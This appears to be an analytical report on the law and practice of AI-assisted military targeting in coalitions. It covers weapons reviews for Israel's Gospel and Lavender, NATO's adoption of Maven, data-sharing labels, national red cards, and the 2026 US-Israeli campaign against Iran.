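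None of these texts specifies how to treat a score. An American officer might argue that a score of 83 is information indicating that the man is a fighter, even if it doesn't necessarily mean an 83 percent chance that he is one. A German officer would have to ask whether doubt remained after checking the score. The American would be wise to ask the same question, because a weak indication does little to satisfy the separate duty to verify.

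The allies differ more sharply on what counts as a military objective. Under the protocol, an object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. The United States uses similar words but interprets them to include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. American lawyers cite the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton in the Civil War, when cotton exports paid for weapons.

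Supporters of the American view argue that an army without money soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so protecting the source of the money makes little sense. Critics reply that the source is too remote from the fighting, and that the same argument could justify bombing almost any export industry. The critics have the better reading of the phrase "military action", though the American view makes practical sense when an enemy depends on one product.

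### Whether Gospel needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to check whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to conduct such reviews.

The United States conducts legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires them. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews were the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. Buchan counts Israel among the states that conduct them, but an article in the legal journal JUSTICE says that Israel, unlike the United States, has not adopted review procedures. The 2016 statement is good evidence that Israel supports reviews, but it doesn't establish that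 anyone reviewed Gospel.

The legal duties that apply to Gospel depend largely on whether it is a "means" of warfare. A common definition of the term includes equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan uses this definition to classify Gospel and Lavender as means of warfare because they help people find targets, even though people make the final decision. A program that only maps terrain would not qualify. Mimran also considers Gospel a means of warfare, though he calls it a decision-support tool and not a weapon.

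Cyber operations provide a precedent. Many states already review cyber capabilities, which look nothing like conventional weapons, according to an article published by the ICRC (2022). The Australian Government, for instance, accepts that a cyber capability sometimes requires an Article 36 review.

Klaudia Klonowska's *Article 36* notes that the treaty defines none of its key terms, which leaves the status of decision-support software unclear. As Trabucco and Larsen summarise her argument, she would look at four things:

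- whether the system could make it harder for a state to obey the law
- whether it is integral to military decisions
- whether it produces intelligence that a commander can act on
- whether it is meant to contribute to harm on the battlefield, and can do so

Gospel would probably meet all four tests. Trabucco and Larsen object that Klonowska overlooks procurement, where testing could address many of the same concerns. Procurement testing would help if it covered legal questions, but an ordinary acceptance test might show only that a program runs quickly and reliably, not that officers can use it lawfully. Trabucco and Larsen suggest that procurement could include a legal review designed for software that isn't a weapon.

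Assaad and Dorsey (2025) raise a stronger objection in *Designing Lawful Military AI*. They think that Gospel and Lavender could in principle pass an Article 36 review, and that the main problem is how armed forces use such systems, including the speed and volume of target generation. Lawyers could approve Lavender on the assumption that analysts would investigate each name, and officers could then skip the investigation.

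A good legal review would anticipate some of this. Because Article 36 covers "some or all" circumstances, reviewers can approve a system with conditions, such as requiring an independent source for every target nomination, but someone would still have to enforce those conditions once the war started. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, argue that reviews of AI used in targeting should test compliance with targeting law as well as the traditional rules on weapons.

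Software also changes after its review. Buchan would require another review after a material change, but not continuous review. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't be a material change, but changing a defensive cyber tool so that it attacks enemy networks would. Retraining an algorithm to recognise tanks in snow is harder to classify. Lowering Lavender's threshold would arguably count if many more of its flags were then wrong, even if the code stayed the same.

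### Which allies review such software

No ally appears to have published a legal review of a target-generation program. Buchan notes that reviews are usually secret, so public rules are only a rough guide to who conducts them.

American policy covers weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general, so it might not cover a program unless the program was an integral part of a weapon. Buchan thinks Israel's Iron Dome qualifies as a single weapon system because its software detects a rocket and directs the interceptor in one continuous chain. Maven fits that model less closely as long as a person chooses each target. Similarly, the Netherlands and Switzerland would consider a sensor when reviewing a missile if the sensor is a critical component of it.

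The UK government (2016) says its Article 36 reviews assure commanders, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. Britain also promises to review a system again after any change in its use or capability. That is a demanding standard for software that engineers update every few weeks, but it is unclear whether Britain applies it to decision-support systems.

Australia's published rules come closest to covering AI decision-support software. The Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review of new or materially modified "weapons, means and methods of warfare" before they enter service. Articles of War's *A Functional Approach* describes three stages for autonomous weapons: advice during design, a decision on legality before use, and monitoring during use. The same process would suit a program like Gospel, although the article describes it for weapons.

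In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Articles of War, 2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recommend spending less effort on whether a system is a "weapon" or a "means". They would ask whether international law regulates any of the system's functions, and then whether forces can use those functions lawfully. This approach is sensible for allies because a partner outside Additional Protocol I could adopt it without conceding that the protocol's Article 36 binds it.

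### When European human-rights law covers a strike abroad

The European Convention on Human Rights gives people another way to challenge a strike, but only if they were within a member state's jurisdiction. Britain, Germany and Turkey belong to the convention, while the United States, Canada and Israel don't. Turkey hasn't joined the main treaty on targeting, but it is still answerable to the European court in Strasbourg.

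The court has been reluctant to extend jurisdiction to bombing. In 2001 it rejected a case over NATO's 1999 attack on a Belgrade television station, because dropping a bomb did not by itself bring the victims within the attackers' jurisdiction. In 2011 it accepted jurisdiction over killings in Basra, in southern Iraq, where British troops had taken on responsibility for security. In 2025 it held Russia responsible for military attacks across Ukraine, which it linked to an attempt to seize and keep territory. An isolated British air strike in the Middle East would probably still fall outside the convention, though the boundary is less certain than it was.

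A government may have to investigate a strike even where its jurisdiction is otherwise limited. In 2009 a German colonel ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing many civilians. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Germany had a duty to investigate the strike and had met it. If software had recommended the tankers as a target, investigators would have needed to know what it showed the colonel and how old its data were.

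Collecting data at home can also create jurisdiction. In 2023 the court held that Britain could violate the privacy of people living abroad by intercepting communications within its own territory. A man abroad might therefore be able to challenge Britain's collection of the phone data that went into his score, even if his family couldn't sue Britain over a strike that killed him.

### Responsibility for helping another state

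Under Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for helping an ally commit an unlawful act, even if it fires no weapons itself. This applies only if the assisting state knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the assisting state committed it. The International Court of Justice has treated this rule as customary law.

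Lawyers disagree about whether the assisting state must intend to facilitate the unlawful act, as the commission's commentary holds, or only know that its help will do so. Target-generation software complicates the question because a state that provides a continuous radar feed may not know which detections lead to strikes. If it knows that its partner repeatedly attacks targets without checking them, it will find it harder to claim ignorance.

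Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions also binds all the allies discussed here to "respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The ICRC interprets this as requiring states to do what they reasonably can to stop their partners' violations, but the United States rejects that interpretation. Buchan argues that the article also requires states to review new weapons and means of warfare before using them. If so, the United States and Israel would have a review duty even though they are not parties to Additional Protocol I. That duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36 of the protocol.

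National courts may also get involved. In 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a case by Yemeni citizens over American use of Ramstein air base in drone operations, but it accepted that Germany could have a duty to protect people abroad if there was a sufficient link to German authority and a serious risk of systematic violations of international law. The court gave the government considerable room to judge whether its ally's legal position was defensible.

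### An oil depot on a shared target list

Suppose a coalition is fighting a state that has joined Additional Protocol I. A program ranks an oil depot fourth on the target list because its exports pay for a third of the enemy's army. Twelve people work there at night, and there are houses nearby.

If army lorries also refuel at the depot, every ally could treat it as a military objective. They would still have to take precautions and weigh the deaths of workers and residents against the military advantage. If all the oil is exported and the depot only brings in money, the allies are likely to disagree about whether it is a military objective.

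| Ally | Could it approve a strike if the depot supplies only money? | What does it risk by supplying data for another ally's strike? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, on its war-sustaining view | Responsibility for assistance if a court rejects that view |
| Germany, the Netherlands and most other NATO members | Probably not | Responsibility for assistance, and in some countries a case in the national courts |
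| United Kingdom | Probably not, though its past practice is ambiguous | The same, plus privacy claims over data intercepted in Britain |
| Turkey | Unclear, because it is outside the protocol but bound by custom | Responsibility for assistance, and possibly a case in Strasbourg |
| Israel | Possibly, since in 2024 it bombed branches of a financial association linked to Hezbollah | Responsibility for assistance if the strike breaks customary law |

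British practice is ambiguous. British aircraft bombed the Omar oilfield in Syria in December 2015, and the defence secretary said the attack had hit Islamic State's revenue. But Islamic State also used oil products itself, so the strike didn't necessarily depend on the American view that sources of revenue can be military targets.

Even the United States would have to show that the attack was proportionate. Losing an export depot might take months to weaken any army unit, so the gain is hard to describe as "concrete and direct". The more civilians the strike was likely to kill, the weaker the case for approving it would be.

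Suppose Germany supplies the depot's coordinates for an American strike, knowing that the only reason for the attack is revenue. If the American interpretation of customary law is correct, the United States commits no wrongful act and Germany isn't responsible under Article 16. If it is wrong, the strike is unlawful and Germany could be responsible, because it provided specific help and knew the relevant facts. Sharing a general feed of satellite images would carry less legal risk for Germany, at least until it learned how the United States was using them.

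The software could hide this disagreement. If it labels the depot a "military objective" under the American definition, a German officer could pass on the coordinates without realising that Germany doesn't accept the reason for the strike. The target file should therefore record whether the depot supplies fuel, money or both. Germany could then withhold the coordinates but still warn the Americans that twelve people work there at night.

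## Connecting national targeting systems inside a coalition

Allies disagreed about targets like the oil depot long before they used AI, and they found several ways to fight together despite those disagreements. Nearly all of these methods require a person to have time to read the target's file and refuse if necessary.

### Caveats, red cards and liaison officers

A national caveat is a limit that a country places on what its forces may do within a coalition. A government might send fighter jets but forbid them to bomb anything inside a town. Planners normally know the caveats in advance, so they can assign targets there to another country's aircraft. A red card is a national representative's right to refuse their country's participation in a particular strike, for instance because the expected civilian harm is more than their government would accept.

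A red card does not necessarily prevent an attack on the target. If the Dutch representative refuses to let Dutch aircraft attack the launcher, the commander can ask the Americans instead. The refusal has more effect if the country provides something the coalition needs and can't replace, such as an airbase.

Liaison officers, who work in an ally's headquarters, can prevent some refusals. They know what their own government will accept, so they can warn planners early or suggest a smaller bomb.

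In 1999 NATO, which then had 19 members, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. Tollast and colleagues recall long debates over whether to strike Serbian infrastructure or concentrate on Serbian forces. Even the senior American officers disagreed. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, pressed for attacks on the troops in Kosovo, while Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, wanted to hit Belgrade hard from the first night. France objected to various targets, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the Belgrade bridges that were still standing. Britain wanted a say in the targets of American B-52s flying from British bases.

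These arguments delayed strikes and annoyed commanders, but they probably also helped 19 governments with very different voters to keep supporting the campaign.

The United States kept some missions, including those of its stealth bombers, in a separate plan that it did not share with allied planners. On 7 May one of those bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had proposed the site believing it was a Yugoslav arms-procurement office, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An ally whose diplomats had visited the new embassy might have recognised the site if the United States had shown it the target.

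### What an ally may know

Limits on releasing intelligence protect secrets, but they can also prevent allies from checking the evidence behind a target. Byman (2025) writes that the American release system favours security over sharing and often defaults to "Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals", even for information that does not involve highly sensitive sources or methods. Allies also hesitate to cooperate, partly because some fear that Washington will use intelligence to manipulate their decisions. An ally with that fear will want to see the evidence for a target as well as its coordinates.

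Foreign disclosure officers work through these rules and move information to coalition partners. Major General Daniel Simpson, a recently retired US Air Force intelligence officer, told an AFCEA conference that changes in release policy were one reason Ukraine had fought so effectively. If Simpson is right, better software alone won't fix the problem, because a faster system that applies the old rules will still withhold the same information.

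### NATO's version of Maven

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the alliance's communications agency, NCIA. Setting the requirements and buying the system took only six months, according to Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA*, which relays a Politico interview.

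NATO's Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). This status means the system met the requirements of NATO's operational command. NATO's security board separately cleared it for the classified network. Its introduction across the subordinate commands was still planned at the time of the announcement, so some headquarters may not yet have been using it.

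By March 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System was running at NATO's supreme headquarters in Belgium and at the joint command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands. The joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start integrating it in April or May, according to Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System by end*. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what it could do. The system has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Users had built more than 50 of their own applications on it by the end of 2025.

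NATO's statements on human approval are less precise than its targeting doctrine. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, promises that human judgment "remains the ultimate authority". Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of the team that runs NATO's Maven, told SIGNAL Media that machines must communicate directly with each other and that "the human can only get involved when they have to". Lubecke added that humans should keep enough control to change the course of a fight that is going badly. These comments described future autonomous warfare, not NATO's current approval procedure. An officer who wrote the rules beforehand and monitors the system could satisfy both statements without approving any individual strike.

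Allied Command Transformation is also developing Next Generation Targeting, which would link members' national systems. It is meant to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000 and to cut the time from information to decision by more than half. If staff examine only those 1,000, the software has in effect excluded the other 9,000. This could cause disputes among allies, because a launcher that threatens one small member might rank below the top 1,000 for the alliance as a whole.

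### Why some members want something else

Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported NATO's adoption of Maven, while France and Germany worried about depending on an American company, according to a Times report relayed by 24 Канал in *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*. Several European armed forces use Maven themselves, but the French and German forces do not, according to Gray's October 2026 Reuters article, *Palantir affirme ne pas pouvoir désactiver le système d'IA de l'OTAN*. Britain also announced a wider partnership with Palantir in September 2025, worth up to £750 million according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*.

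France is testing its own AI command system, Arcadia, which it used in a NATO exercise in 2026. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. In April the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven, saying it was inconceivable to give a private company's employees access to the national military database. The Dutch are divided over Palantir, and their parliament has called for an alternative within two years.

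European worries grew in October, when Ukraine reported new restrictions on its use of Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered the drones that intercept Russian attacks. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, but American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations. Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, responded that neither the company nor the American government could switch off NATO's Maven.

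Mosley has an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but the claim that there is no off switch is plausible because NATO runs the system on its own servers and controls the updates. Even so, if Palantir stopped supplying updates, Maven might keep running for months while its security and detection models fell behind.

*Lessons That Transfer* (Sweijs, Feldhusen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Dutch army, recommends building a European system as a fallback and eventual replacement, despite the cost. That would take time, and Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French head of Allied Command Transformation, said in May that as far as he knew, Palantir had no competitor at present. The alliance will therefore probably spend years connecting Maven to a mix of national systems.

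### How software decides what an ally may see

NATO's Maven uses confidentiality labels to automate part of the disclosure officer's job. STANAG 4774 defines the alliance's standard format for these labels, and STANAG 4778 defines the standard way to attach them to files. The system complies with both, according to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

Suppose Germany gives NATO a satellite image of the town where the launcher is hidden. Germany states who may see the image and what they may use it for, and the NATO staff responsible for the data turn those limits into rules. When an officer opens the map, the system checks the image's label against the officer's identity and permissions, then shows or omits the image. In Lubecke's example, a country supplies a commercial image marked "not for targeting", and a tag keeps it out of the targeting part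 of the software.

This is more reliable than trusting thousands of people to remember what they may forward. It also gives a country a kind of red card over its data, which an ordinary red card over its aircraft does not cover. But in the example, if the commercial image shows a playground beside the shed, the officer reviewing the strike won't see the playground. A better label would let allies use the image to reject a target but not to find one.

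Derived information is harder to control. A program might detect the launcher in the German image and put a yellow box on the shared map. If the label applies only to the image, the box will reach people who aren't allowed to see the image. If every product inherits the strictest label among its sources, a list that draws on twenty countries' data may be visible to almost nobody. NATO can choose rules between these extremes, but a person has to decide when a conclusion no longer reveals its source.

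### One nomination crosses a border

There is little public research on how allies pass machine-generated targets to each other. In July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco announced a separate paper on coalition decision-making, but it does not appear to have been published by early December. The closest work is an August article by Sophie Mayo, Probasco and Lauren Kahn on what Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand can learn from NATO. CSET's *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026) summarises that article. NATO also does not appear to have published a list of the details that must accompany a target nomination, so the following case is invented.

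Suppose one ally's software scores sheds and garages from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to hide a launcher, and its army accepts anything above 60. One shed scores 71, based on a 12-day-old radar image and on phones that intelligence officers associate with a missile crew. An analyst looks at the file for two minutes and accepts the shed as a target. A second ally has the nearest aircraft, but its rules require separate confirmation before a target goes on the list.

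| | In the sender's system | In the file that arrives | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Exact coordinates | The same coordinates | Measure them again on its own images |
| Description | "Probable launcher" | "Launcher" | Watch the shed with a drone |
| Confidence score | 71, with a threshold of 60 | Nothing | Ask how often the sender is wrong at that threshold |
| Source | Radar image and phone intercepts | "Allied intelligence" | Ask whether its own reports share the source |
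| Date of last check | 12 days ago | Today, when the file arrived | Take a new image |
| Human review | One analyst for two minutes | "Validated" | Carry out its own validation |

A target file could lose information for innocent reasons when one ally sends it to another. The sender may withhold the source to protect its intercepts. The receiver's software may have no field for the score, and a score of 71 from an unfamiliar program would mean little to the receiver anyway. On import, the system may replace the date of the last check with the date of arrival, which makes an old file look recent.

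The receiver can still take a new image, look for houses and hospitals nearby, consult its own no-strike list and make its own estimate of civilian harm. But it can't check whether the phones belong to a missile crew, because it doesn't know phones were involved.

That ignorance can also cause the rule about separate confirmation to fail. The receiver's analyst searches the national database and finds a report from last month that links the shed to missile troops. The report came from the same phones, through another allied agency, but it looks like a second source.

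Suppose 60 out of 100 such nominations are correct. An independent check that confirms 90 percent of the real launchers and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the empty sheds would pass 58 nominations, of which 54 (93 percent) would be correct. If the check only finds the sender's evidence again, all 100 pass and 40 are wrong, even though the receiver has followed its own rule each time.

Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that allies need compatible ways to record where data came from, what limits apply, what the system did and who authorised the result, but don't need identical AI models. The paper is conceptual and includes no tests, but its list matches the information that goes missing between national targeting systems. Allies could also share much of this information with little risk to secrecy. The date of the last check is rarely sensitive, and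 a code number for each source would show when two reports share an origin without identifying it.

The Strategist's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* reports that Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official, suggested AI could eventually translate between national standards, of which NATO has about 2,000. This would work well for map formats and units of measurement, but it would be risky for a word like "validated", which could mean a two-minute review in one army and confirmation by two sources in another. Translating one army's "validated" into the other's would produce a readable file but hide the most important difference, which is how each army checked the target.

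### Whether anyone can refuse in seconds

A complete file doesn't help a national representative who has no time to read it. In RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, guest contributor Burak Oktenli argues that a red card requires enough time for someone to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis, and to withhold consent. If AI shrinks the targeting cycle to seconds, governments would formally keep the right to refuse but would no longer have time to use it. Oktenli adds that NATO's current standards don't define how a red card should work at that speed.

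Oktenli compares two American operations. In June 2025, bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on Iranian nuclear sites after planners spent years matching the weapons to the targets. An ally could in principle have inspected that work before the aircraft took off. In the much larger campaign of February 2026, Oktenli sees no fixed point at which anyone had to confirm the data were current, and blames this for the strike on the school in Minab.

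The comparison makes the 2026 campaign sound faster than it was. Admiral Cooper was describing particular processes when he said that AI turned hours into seconds. Staff had days to review the first day's targets, even if the review was hurried. When targets stay in a bank for weeks or months, an ally could have a long time to object. That depends on when the list's owner shares it, and no software prevents the owner from sharing it early.

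The argument is much stronger for a launcher that has just appeared on a road. But a government can write many of its refusals in advance, as it already does with caveats. It might rule out taking part in strikes on:

- any object that only earns money for the enemy
- anything within 300 metres of a listed school or hospital
- any target where staff expect more than five civilian deaths

Software can apply these rules in less than a second. The country's aircraft can attack the launcher if it is alone on an empty road but not if it is beside a hospital, and no representative has to object in person. The government might also require a phone call whenever the estimate is between one and five deaths. NATO's Next Generation Targeting project is already meant to feed rules of engagement and legal thresholds into the targeting software. National refusals could be entered the same way, though the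 published description doesn't mention them.

Written rules also leave the representative fewer cases to judge. Suppose a country's forces are due to take part in 50 of a day's 1,000 strikes, and its rules settle 40 of those. The representative has ten left, which a small team could handle. Some of the ten will still allow only a minute for a decision, so the government has to decide what happens when nobody answers in time. Treating silence as refusal preserves the red card but lets some launchers escape. If silence counts as consent, what Oktenli fears will happen in the cases that most need a person.

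This solution is weak because a rule depends on accurate data. The database listed the Minab site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a rule against attacking schools would not have blocked the strike. A human representative with the same file might have missed the error too, but could at least have asked how old the picture was. The government could also add a rule to refuse to take part if the newest image is more than 30 days old or has no date. This might have stopped an ally from joining a strike like the one on Minab, provided the file still contained the true date when it arrived.

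Oktenli would probably accept most of this, since the commentary recommends that allies settle authority and check data before an operation. Prewritten rules can preserve a country's right to refuse kinds of strike it already knows it opposes, but someone still has to notice when a particular target looks wrong, and Oktenli is right that the process needs a pause for that.

### Two systems, two answers

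Allies that use different software may attack the same target and waste scarce weapons, one problem that Tollast and colleagues raise in discussing Britain's Digital Targeting Web. Two programs might record the same launcher at positions 40 metres apart, once as "launcher" and once as "heavy vehicle", and two headquarters might each send a missile that takes a year to replace. A shared list with one number per target would prevent most of this, as long as someone merges the duplicates.

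The other, more dangerous problem is that one ally's system may flag a site as a risk to civilians while another's, which is not connected to it, wrongly approves the site for attack. The first ally may have a recent report of families sheltering there that never reaches the second. The second ally could then kill them even if its review was careful and lawful by its own rules.

Putting all 32 NATO members on one platform would help them share warnings, but it would also spread mistakes. If they all rely on the same record, their 32 reviews may catch few more errors than one review would. A separate French system could catch an error in Maven because it uses different data and models, but only if the two systems are connected well enough for the French warning to arrive before the strike.

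Allies could share warnings about civilians even where they won't share target files. "Do not strike this building without calling us" reveals much less than the intelligence behind it. The simplest rule would be that any ally's warning pauses a strike until a person has reviewed it, but false warnings would then delay valid strikes. If ten countries' systems each wrongly flag 2 percent of valid targets, and their errors are unrelated, about 18 percent of valid targets would get at least one false warning. A pause would do almost no harm when a target has been on file for months, but for a loaded launcher on the road, allies would have to agree beforehand whose warning can stop the strike, and for how long.

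## What joint operations have revealed

The best evidence of how allies delegate would be a record of one target passing through two countries' systems, including the checks each country made. No government appears to have published such a record. The public evidence consists of press accounts of joint campaigns, some official strike totals, a Dutch inquiry into a 2015 air strike, and announcements about military exercises.

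Each case in the table is graded on its sources and on what it can show about the use of AI, because a well-documented strike may have involved no AI.

| Case | How good are the sources? | What can it show about delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| US-Israeli campaign against Iran, 2026 | Fair: official totals, plus unnamed officers talking to the press | Who took which targets, but not how carefully each side checked them |
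| American targeting help for Ukraine, from 2022 | Fair: detailed, but largely from one newspaper investigation | What one army passed to another, and what it held back |
| American targeting help for Saudi Arabia, 2026 | Weak: second-hand reports of what unnamed officials said | Very little so far |
| Dutch strike on Hawija, 2015 | Good: an official inquiry | Nothing about AI, but a lot about relying on an ally's intelligence |
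| Multinational exercises, 2025–26 | Mixed: organisers' announcements and press reports | How fast software works, but not how national reviews differ |

### Planning a war together

The United States and Israel each reviewed the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, and officers from both militaries met around November to compare conclusions. They agreed that Iran would retaliate against both countries if either attacked, which made a joint offensive more attractive, according to Ynet's *'War in English'*. In January, Major General Shlomi Binder, the head of Israeli military intelligence, spent three days in Washington passing on lessons from June. The quality of Israel's planning and intelligence surprised the Americans, according to Ynet's *IDF intelligence chief visits US, focused on achieving air superiority over Iran*.

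Israel also brought its target bank to the joint planning. The Economist reports that the bank had thousands of entries, including the headquarters and homes of Iranian leaders, military bases, missile launchers, factories and civilian infrastructure, and that it listed the munitions needed for each. If an American aircraft carrying a different weapon took over one of these targets, staff would have had to match the weapon to the target and estimate civilian harm again.

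During the war, staff from both sides sat together in coordination cells in both countries, where they pooled intelligence and targets, analysed the targets and decided who would strike what. Ynet reports more than 4,000 conversations a day between the parties, some directly between aircraft. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that each military also had officers at the other's command posts (The Washington Times, 2026).

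With that many conversations, people probably handled much of the coordination between the two forces. Nothing published so far suggests that Maven and the Israeli systems passed targets to each other automatically.

The accounts leave out how thoroughly American staff checked the launchers that American forces took from Israel's target bank. The staff may have validated each one from scratch or accepted Israel's file after a quick look, and "analysing targets together" could describe either. If they accepted the file, the American strike would have depended on Israeli software and Israeli reviewers, whatever rules the Pentagon applied to Maven.

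### What the strike totals count

Official statements show roughly how the pace of American strikes changed. Admiral Cooper said that American forces hit nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours, according to *Similarities and differences in US and Israeli targets and objectives* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026). Israel National News reported that Cooper announced the 10,000th target on 25 March, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 13,000 by 6 April. The averages in the table are approximate because most of these figures are rounded.

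| Period | American targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 100 hours | 1,000 | 320 |
| 4 to 25 March | 8,000 | 380 |
| 25 March to 6 April | 3,000 | 250 |

The pace on the first day was more than two and a half times that of any later period. It may have dropped because staff had prepared the opening targets in advance and then had to find or recheck many of the later ones, or because aircraft, crews or weapons were in short supply. The slowdown therefore doesn't show how fast the software could supply new targets.

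Caine said in April that about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That works out to roughly 105 a day. The other 9,000 were presumably deliberate targets, which staff could in principle have reviewed well before the strike. Differences in how much allies delegate would matter most for the dynamic targets, since they left the least time to check the system's output. Israel doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure.

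The total also mixes very different kinds of target. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) lists seven categories, from air defences to naval mines, but these account for about 7,500 targets, leaving some 5,500 without a published description. None of the official totals separates targets that software proposed from those that analysts found, or American nominations from Israeli ones.

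Israel's early figures count munitions and sorties rather than targets. FDD's Long War Journal reports more than 6,000 munitions by 5 March and more than 1,600 sorties by 3 March. One strike on a government compound in Tehran reportedly used over 250 bombs, so 6,000 munitions could mean a few hundred targets or several thousand. The ratio of these figures to the American ones is therefore not a meaningful comparison of the two countries' software.

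Some of the best-known gains from AI in the campaign did not involve choosing targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That helped crews avoid Iranian threats.

A longer target list did not settle the war. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that in July, after two weeks of renewed strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper advised stopping because forces had already hit most of the designated targets there. Cooper also said that 20 percent of the targets designated for the main campaign had not been hit. If the 13,000 were the other 80 percent, the full list had about 16,000 targets.

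O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, takes Cooper's warning to mean that targets across Iran had mostly run out, which is a broader claim than Axios reported. The article's account of the result is better supported. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the strait. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

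### What the European general compared

In The Economist's March article, an unnamed European general said that Israel lets its decision-support systems generate targets with more freedom than "I would ever have been given". The remark is one piece of evidence that Israel delegates more than its allies.

The general was comparing Israel's authority with his own, not with that of the United States. A European officer works under rules set by a national government or NATO, and these may be stricter or looser than American ones.

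Hvylya, citing The Economist, later added a comparison, writing that Israel's autonomy in generating targets "exceeds anything the United States has permitted its own commanders". It also described the general as having direct knowledge of both countries' operations, which The Economist's article does not say. Someone who read only Hvylya's version would think an insider had compared the two allies during the Iran campaign and found Israel's rules looser.

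The remark is also about generating targets, not approving them. The same Economist article reports that people in both forces normally approve each target. Both can be true, since Israeli officers described accepting Lavender's names one by one.

One reason to take the general seriously is that he wasn't hostile to the technology. He called the acceleration he had seen "alchemy". But it is unclear how he knew what Israel permits, which steps he meant, or whether he meant Gaza or Iran.

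The testimony about Lavender is better evidence of Israeli practice, because it comes from officers who used the system. Comparing Israel with the United States would require similar testimony from the Americans who reviewed targets in Iran, including how long they spent on each file and what they opened. The officials who described the Minab inquiry gave some of these details for one target, but a single failure can't show what was normal. In March, both governments declined to discuss exactly how they were using AI in the war, according to Mint's *How AI is turbocharging the war in Iran*.

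### Why each ally took the targets it did

The two militaries divided Iran partly by area. In strikes on surface-to-surface missiles, Israel focused on the west and centre of the country and the United States on the south. Ynet reports that the missiles Iran fired at American bases had ranges of only about 300 to 400 kilometres and were different from those it fired at Israel. Each ally may therefore have mostly hunted the launchers that threatened its own people.

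They also divided the work by type of target. Only the Americans struck Iran's navy, and their bombers, which Israel doesn't have, attacked missile sites deep underground. Israel hunted Iran's leaders and, by its military's count, had killed more than 250 senior officials about a month into the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*.

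American officials told the newspaper that this split reflected each side's capabilities, not a legal bar. The US killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 supports their account. Israel had spent years recruiting sources inside the Iranian government and hacking street cameras, payment systems and the hubs that carry Iran's internet traffic. A new AI platform searched the resulting data for clues to leaders' locations and behavior.

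The allies' aims differed too. One American official said "we're working together but we have our own objectives". Netanyahu wanted to end the threat from the Iranian regime, while Hegseth at first listed missiles, missile production, the navy and the nuclear programme. A government has more reason to kill a regime's leaders if it wants to bring the regime down than if it wants to destroy its navy.

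Capabilities and aims explain most of the division, even if both armies trust their software equally. Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment had the impression that Washington had left the "dirty jobs" to Israel and was happy to benefit. If so, the United States may have been avoiding political responsibility rather than following stricter rules on AI.

Stricter American checking could still have played a part. The coordination cells probably have the records to test this, but the records would need to show which targets one side offered and the other declined, and why. If American staff repeatedly rejected Israeli nominations because the evidence was thin or old, rather than because an Israeli aircraft was closer, that would suggest stricter validation.

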